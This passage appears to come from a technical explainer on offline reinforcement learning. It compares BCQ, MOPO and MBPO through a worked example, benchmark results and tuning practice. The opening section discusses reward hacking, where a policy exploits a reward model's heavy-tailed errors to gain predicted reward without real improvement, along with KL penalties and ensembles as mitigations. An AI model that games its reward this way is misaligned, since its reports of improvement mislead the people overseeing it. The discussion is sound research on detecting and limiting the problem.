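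How much a KL penalty helps also depends on how often the predicted reward is very wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, a policy can get an arbitrarily high predicted reward with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. Suppose the predicted reward is a million points too high for one in a trillion of the original policy's responses. A new policy that gives such a response one time in a thousand raises the average predicted reward by about 1,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. Its other responses are no better or worse than before.

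If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty leads to better responses. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails. Independence is a stronger assumption, since a reward model's largest errors may well occur on particular kinds of bad response.

A KL penalty doesn't account for how accurate the reward model is on a given response. Pessimistic ensembles try to, by training several reward models and using the lowest score, or the average score minus a multiple of the variance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that both versions reduced reward hacking, especially in best-of-N sampling, and worked well with a small KL penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles did not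 eliminate reward hacking, because their members often made similar errors. If every member overrates long answers, for example, even the lowest score is too high. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in their final training, but still shared some errors.

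## How do the three defences compare on the same problem?

BCQ, MOPO and MBPO guard against different errors, and few experiments test more than one of them on the same data. A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how their choices differ.

### One state and three actions

An agent has three possible actions in its starting state, and later rewards count in full, with no discount.

- The logged action ends the episode with a return of 1. The model predicts this correctly, with no uncertainty.
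- Action g is missing from the data. It ends the episode with a return of 2, which the model predicts correctly with an uncertainty of 0.2.
- Action f is missing too. It starts a five-step path that pays nothing until the last step, where the agent loses 5. The model wrongly predicts a gain of 3 there. Its uncertainty is 0.4 at each step, or 2 in total.

The best choice is g. An agent that plans in the model without any protection picks f, expects 3 and gets −5.

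BCQ picks the logged action and gets 1. Neither f nor g appears in the data, and BCQ has no model to distinguish the safe g from the unsafe f, so avoiding f also means giving up g.

MOPO can distinguish g from f. If its rollouts run to the end of the episode, it assigns g a value of 2 − 0.2λ and f a value of 3 − 2λ.

| λ | Logged action | g | f | MOPO's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | f |
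| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | f |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | g |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 | −5 | g |
| 6 | 1 | 0.8 | −9 | Logged action |

MOPO picks f when λ is below about 0.56, g from there up to 5, and the logged action above 5. Its value for f is a lower bound on the true return of −5 only when λ is at least 4. Between 0.56 and 4, MOPO still makes the best choice, g, even though the penalty is too small for its guarantee to hold, because the choice depends only on the order of the penalised returns.

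That order depends on the uncertainty estimates. If all the networks made the same mistake about f, so that its total uncertainty was 0.1 instead of 2, MOPO would value f at 3 − 0.1λ. That is higher than its value for g at every λ, so MOPO would never choose g. It would switch from f to the logged action only above λ = 20. BCQ would still pick the logged action.

MBPO has no penalty. Five-step rollouts reach the false reward of 3 at the end of f's path, so the agent picks f. Two-step rollouts never reach that reward, so the value of f comes from the critic's value for the state after the second step. That is an edge-of-reach state, so the critic never trains on it. The choice now depends on an arbitrary starting value instead of the model's error. The agent picks g if that value starts at 0 and f if it starts at 10.

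A penalty may not fix this. With two-step rollouts, MOPO subtracts only the uncertainty of the first two steps, so an initial value of 10 makes f worth 10 − 0.8λ. This stays above the logged action's value of 1 until λ reaches 11.25, when the agent switches from f to the logged action. The value of g has already fallen below the logged action's at λ = 5, so again no setting of λ makes the agent choose g.

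The same mistake is temporary online. An MBPO agent that picks f loses 5 points, and the new transitions enter its replay buffer. The retrained model can then predict the loss, and the agent switches to g. One trial is enough in this example because the outcome is fixed, although a neural network might need more. The trial earns 6 points less than the logged action would have, but g earns 1 point more per episode than the logged action, so the agent breaks even after six more episodes.

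BCQ does well here partly because the logged return is reliable. If the data also contained a bad action that was tried once and got a high return by luck, BCQ would probably choose that action, while the predictions of MOPO's networks might differ for it, leading MOPO to penalise it.

### What each method restricts

| | BCQ | MOPO | MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Actions, to those like the logged ones | Rewards, which it lowers where the model is uncertain | Time in the model, to k steps from a real state |
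| Error it addresses | Wrong values for unlogged actions | Wrong predictions that a policy could exploit | Prediction errors that build up over many steps |
| Intended setting | Offline | Offline | Online |
| What it assumes | The data contain good actions with reliable outcomes | Uncertainty is high where the model is wrong | New data will correct the model and the critic |
| Can it leave the data? | Barely | Yes, if the predicted gain exceeds the penalty | Yes, with no penalty |
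| Typical failure | It misses a better action that nobody logged | It trusts a confident but wrong prediction, or a large penalty keeps it from a good action | Offline, it trusts untrained values at the ends of rollouts |
| What needs tuning | The number of candidates and the size of the corrections | λ, k and the ensemble | k, the share of imagined data and the number of updates |

MOPO already includes MBPO's short rollouts, so the methods are not strict alternatives. In the example, with λ = 1, two-step rollouts and an initial value of 0 after the second step, MOPO values f at −0.8 and g at 1.8. The short rollouts leave out the false reward, and the penalty lowers f's value further because of the uncertainty on its first two steps.

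Suppose the agent also applies a behaviour constraint that subtracts 2.5 from the value of any unlogged action. With full rollouts and λ = 1, the agent then avoids f even if all the networks are confidently wrong about it, because f is worth 0.4 and the logged action is worth 1. But the value of g drops to −0.7, so the agent makes the same choice as BCQ. Combining defences protects against more kinds of error but also rules out more good actions.

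### BCQ and MOPO on the NeoRL tasks

In *NeoRL*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) ran BCQ and MOPO under one protocol. Their benchmark has 51 tasks, covering the three D4RL robots, an industrial control simulator with delayed rewards, trading in 30 stocks, and energy storage in buildings. The data come from policies that reach about 25%, 50% or 75% of an expert's return, and most datasets are available with 99, 999 and 9,999 trajectories. The data are narrow because the benchmark imitates the cautious operation of real systems.

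For each method and task, they trained policies with several settings and kept the one with the best average return in the real environment. The table gives the number of tasks on which each method beat behavioural cloning, and the number on which BCQ beat MOPO.

| Domain | Tasks | BCQ beat cloning | MOPO beat cloning | BCQ beat MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Hopper | 9 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
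| Walker2d | 9 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Industrial control | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stock trading | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Energy storage | 9 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 51 | 23 | 13 | 33 |

BCQ did better than MOPO overall, but the result depended heavily on the domain. On 999 medium-quality trajectories from HalfCheetah, MOPO scored 7,958, compared with 6,077 for cloning and 5,664 for BCQ. On the matching Hopper dataset, MOPO scored 20, compared with 1,528 for cloning and 1,630 for BCQ. One likely reason is that a HalfCheetah episode continues whatever the robot does, while a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a wrong prediction about balance lowers the score much more in Hopper.

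MOPO also did worse on good data. It beat cloning on all six HalfCheetah datasets of low or medium quality but lost to it on all three of high quality. Qin and colleagues suggest that better policies produce less varied data, which makes the model less accurate. This fits the example, where a model helps by finding a better action than the logged one, and a good logged action leaves less room for improvement.

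BCQ did worse than a random policy on all nine industrial tasks, and MOPO did so on eight. Where BCQ beat MOPO on these tasks, it was only slightly better, and both were still worse than random.

In a statistical test on the methods' average ranks over the 51 tasks, MOPO was significantly worse than cloning, and BCQ was not significantly different from it. Only CQL was significantly better than cloning, beating it on 43 tasks. PLAS, an extension of BCQ that learns which vectors to feed into the VAE's decoder, beat cloning on 28.

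These results are good evidence that MOPO's success on D4RL's mixed datasets does not carry over to narrow data, but weaker evidence about the best MOPO could do. Qin and colleagues say that MOPO is sensitive to λ and rollout length, and that it may need more tuning on the other tasks. Lu and colleagues later got good D4RL scores on Hopper with far larger penalties and far longer rollouts than MOPO originally used, settings that a search close to the original values would have missed.

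### Adding a behaviour constraint to a model

The NeoRL study also tested MB-PPO, which is close to MBPO run offline. It starts ten-step rollouts from logged states and applies no uncertainty penalty, but it trains the policy with PPO instead of SAC. On its own, it beat cloning on 15 of the 51 tasks. With a KL penalty that kept the policy close to a cloned one, it beat cloning on 29, more than BCQ or MOPO did.

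On the medium-quality Hopper dataset with 999 trajectories, the KL penalty raised MB-PPO's return from 53 to 2,312. But on stock trading, MB-PPO did better without the penalty on four of the six datasets. The penalty seems to help most where leaving the data is dangerous, and in trading a bad decision loses some money but does not end the episode.

Jackson and colleagues tested a similar combination in "A Clean Slate for Offline RL". Their algorithm, MoBRAC, generates rollouts from a MOPO model and trains the policy with ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC that penalises departures from the logged actions separately in the actor and the critic. They report that MoBRAC beat the earlier model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. They argue that researchers had paid too little attention to how model-based methods train their policies, since the methods the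 paper examined all used variants of SAC or CQL.

### How much tuning does a score include?

In the example, MOPO's result depends on someone choosing λ between 0.56 and 5. Trying several values in the real environment would show which ones work, but would also mean taking action f at least once. A benchmark score usually doesn't reflect these trials.

| Study | BCQ | MOPO | MBPO | Datasets | How the settings were chosen |
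|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO paper | No | Yes | Yes | 12 from D4RL | Best real return for each dataset |
| NeoRL | Yes | Yes | No | 51 | Best real return over 1,000 episodes per policy |
| A Clean Slate | No | Yes | No | 9 | A limited number of real episodes |
| JumpStart | Yes | No | No | 114 | About 200 trials, each tested for 100 episodes |

Jackson and colleagues measured how performance depends on the number of test episodes used to choose a policy. For each algorithm and dataset, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from a fixed range. They then repeatedly took eight of these policies and simulated choosing among them with a limited number of test episodes. A bandit algorithm decided which policy to test next, and each test gave the return of a single episode. The score after N episodes is the true average return of the policy that looked best at that point.

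One study ran ten algorithms on nine datasets: three for walking robots, three for a robot hand holding a pen, two for mazes and one for a kitchen task. No algorithm did well on all of them. ReBRAC was the best on five datasets for at least some budgets of test episodes, and IQL was the best on four. On the six datasets that didn't involve walking robots, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth at any budget and failed to beat behaviour cloning.

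MOPO's poor result partly reflects the settings. Jackson and colleagues took each algorithm's range of settings from the paper that introduced it, and the three model-based methods had been designed and tuned for walking robots. The experiment therefore shows that the published methods don't transfer to other tasks without changes, though uncertainty penalties might still work on those tasks.

Testing more policies did not always lead to a better choice. On Hopper, some ReBRAC policies scored high in their best episode but had a mediocre average. Suppose policy A always scores 80, while policy B scores 100 half the time and 20 otherwise, for an average of 60. After one episode each, B looks better half the time, so the expected score of the chosen policy is 70. With one policy like A and seven like B, at least one of the seven will almost certainly score 100 on its first try, so the expected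 score drops to about 60. Testing each policy several times would fix this, but a designer may not have enough episodes to do so.

The number of policies a designer can test can also change which method ranks higher. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) reanalysed results from NeoRL and found that the preference between CRR, a model-free method, and BREMEN, a model-based one, switched once the designer could test eight policies. A table with only the best scores after extensive testing would not help a designer who can test fewer policies choose between methods.

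Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, studied tuning on a much larger scale. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms, including BCQ, CQL and IQL. None of the ten was model-based. Tuning one algorithm on a single dataset could use about 20,000 real episodes, from about 200 trials of 100 episodes each.

BCQ beat IQL on 49 shared datasets when both used the settings from their original papers or the closest available ones, but IQL did better after tuning. In 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds. Many papers run five seeds of a badly tuned baseline, which does not account for the larger source of uncertainty. Most of the improvement from tuning on continuous tasks came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms kept changing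 after that.

The discount factor was BCQ's most influential setting on continuous tasks, while the learning rate was the most influential on Atari. Researchers who tune only the strength of each method's defence can therefore mistake the effect of a poor discount factor for a weakness in the defence.

### Tuning with fewer real episodes

Reusing settings from other problems can save episodes. Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of trials from each of a set of environments and used the median value of each numerical setting as a new default. They tested these defaults for six algorithms, including BCQ, on 25 environments that they had not used to choose them. The average of the middle half of the scores rose from 0.47 with a software library's defaults to 0.70 with the new ones, compared with 0.93 after full tuning. The new defaults therefore gave half the benefit of full tuning without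 any policy runs in the new environment.

MOPO's λ probably would not transfer as well. The test did not include it, and Lu and colleagues' search on D4RL found best values ranging from about 2 to 39. The best value may vary this much because, as in the three-action example, the useful range of λ depends on how the model's errors compare with its uncertainty estimates, and both change with the model and the data.

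Another option is to rank the candidate policies with the logged data alone. Qin and colleagues tried this on nine Walker2d datasets with fitted Q evaluation, which trains a new Q-function for each policy and ranks the policies by their average estimated value. They scored the top-ranked policy on a scale where 0 is the worst candidate and 1 the best. It was below average on every dataset, and its mean score was 0.09, while a policy chosen at random would have scored 0.43.

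Extrapolation error is a likely cause, since the policies with the highest estimates tend to be those that the Q-function overestimates. According to Omi and colleagues, however, an earlier study of ten control tasks by Tom Le Paine and others found that the method could often rank policies well. That study covered cloning and two critic-based methods, whereas the NeoRL candidates came from all the algorithms tested, including those that train in a model. Policies trained in a model may go further from the data, which would make them harder to evaluate.

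### The choice of datasets

Which method wins a benchmark also depends on the datasets it contains. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of their 57 continuous datasets at each of four sizes. With 12 datasets, as many as in MOPO's main table, 24% of the subsets had a different winner from the full benchmark on both measures. With 20 datasets, 15% did. BCQ came clearly first on one subset of 12, although it did not lead on the full set.

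ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, performed best on all the continuous tasks. BCQ was best on a group of mazes in which the agent steers a point, and on data from scripted controllers. IQL did well on the walking robots and on data from reinforcement learning agents. BCQ's result on scripted data fits its design, because a scripted controller produces consistent actions that a generative model can copy easily, and the Q-network only has to choose among them.

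In Omi and colleagues' comparison, BCQ did poorly on Atari, where simple cloning of the trajectories with the highest returns came first. BCQ had beaten every other offline algorithm on all nine games in the earlier Atari test, but that test used 10 million transitions per game from a single agent, while Omi and colleagues used 100,000. They also covered more games and tuned each algorithm. With a hundredth of the data, BCQ may have too few examples to learn values that improve on imitation.

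Rankings on data from one kind of source also poorly predicted rankings on data from another. Omi and colleagues grouped the datasets by whether people, scripts, cloned policies, reinforcement learning agents, or a mixture of planners and agents had produced them. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings, the average agreement between groups was about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. All the D4RL data on which Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with other methods came from reinforcement learning agents or random policies, so those results are weak evidence of how MOPO would perform on data from human operators.

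### Reading scores from different papers

None of these studies runs BCQ, MOPO and MBPO together, and the MOPO paper's results can't be combined with those from other papers to complete the comparison. Its D4RL and out-of-distribution tables compare MOPO with BEAR and BRAC, not BCQ. Beating BEAR does not imply beating BCQ on the same data, since BEAR's advantage over BCQ came from particular datasets and settings.

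Even MOPO's own scores vary widely between papers. Jackson and colleagues reimplemented it and ran it on the same robots and types of data:

| Dataset | MOPO paper | Reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.3 | 72.8 |
| hopper-medium | 28.0 | 46.6 |
| walker2d-medium | 17.8 | 81.3 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 23.7 | 25.2 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 44.6 | 110.0 |
| walker2d-mixed | 39.0 | 11.7 |

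Over all twelve datasets, MOPO averages 54.2 in the reimplementation and 36.7 in the original paper. The retuned version that Sims and colleagues used for comparison averaged 70.3. These versions of MOPO differ by more than many pairs of competing methods do. The differences may come from the datasets, the code or the settings, but the cause can't be identified from the averages alone. The reimplementation's score of 46.6 on hopper-medium is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 51.1 over five seeds.

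D4RL's "v0" and "v2" datasets share names such as hopper-medium but contain different trajectories, so Omi and colleagues warn against copying scores from one version to the other. Their data come from Minari, a maintained successor to D4RL with newer environments, so their scores aren't directly comparable with D4RL scores either.

The scores are also scaled differently. D4RL uses a fixed expert return for each robot as the reference, while Omi and colleagues use the dataset's average return. A Hopper policy that matches its mediocre data would score 1 on their scale, which could be mistaken for expert performance.

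Comparing a method with the average return in its dataset can also be misleading when the data-collecting policy includes deliberate noise, because removing the noise alone improves the return. On Hopper, one of NeoRL's high-quality policies had a return of 1,551 with the noise and 2,294 without it. MB-PPO with the KL penalty beat the noisy policies on 78% of the tasks but the noiseless ones on only 65%. Qin and colleagues recommend comparing against the noiseless policy, because a company would already be running it.

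Papers still commonly copy scores from earlier work. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) takes MOPO's NeoRL scores from the original benchmark paper because MOPO has no official implementation for those tasks. Any weakness in the original tuning therefore carries over. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) reruns MOPO, CQL, IQL, RAMBO and MOBILE from a shared code library. This removes differences in datasets and most differences in code, but the new method may still be tuned more carefully than the old ones.

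Newer benchmarks may not fill the gap. NeoRL2 adds time delays and outside disturbances to tasks based on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare. According to *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, the baselines commonly reported on it include behaviour cloning, CQL, TD3+BC, RAMBO and MOBILE, but not BCQ, MOPO or MBPO. TD3+BC has the highest total score among them.
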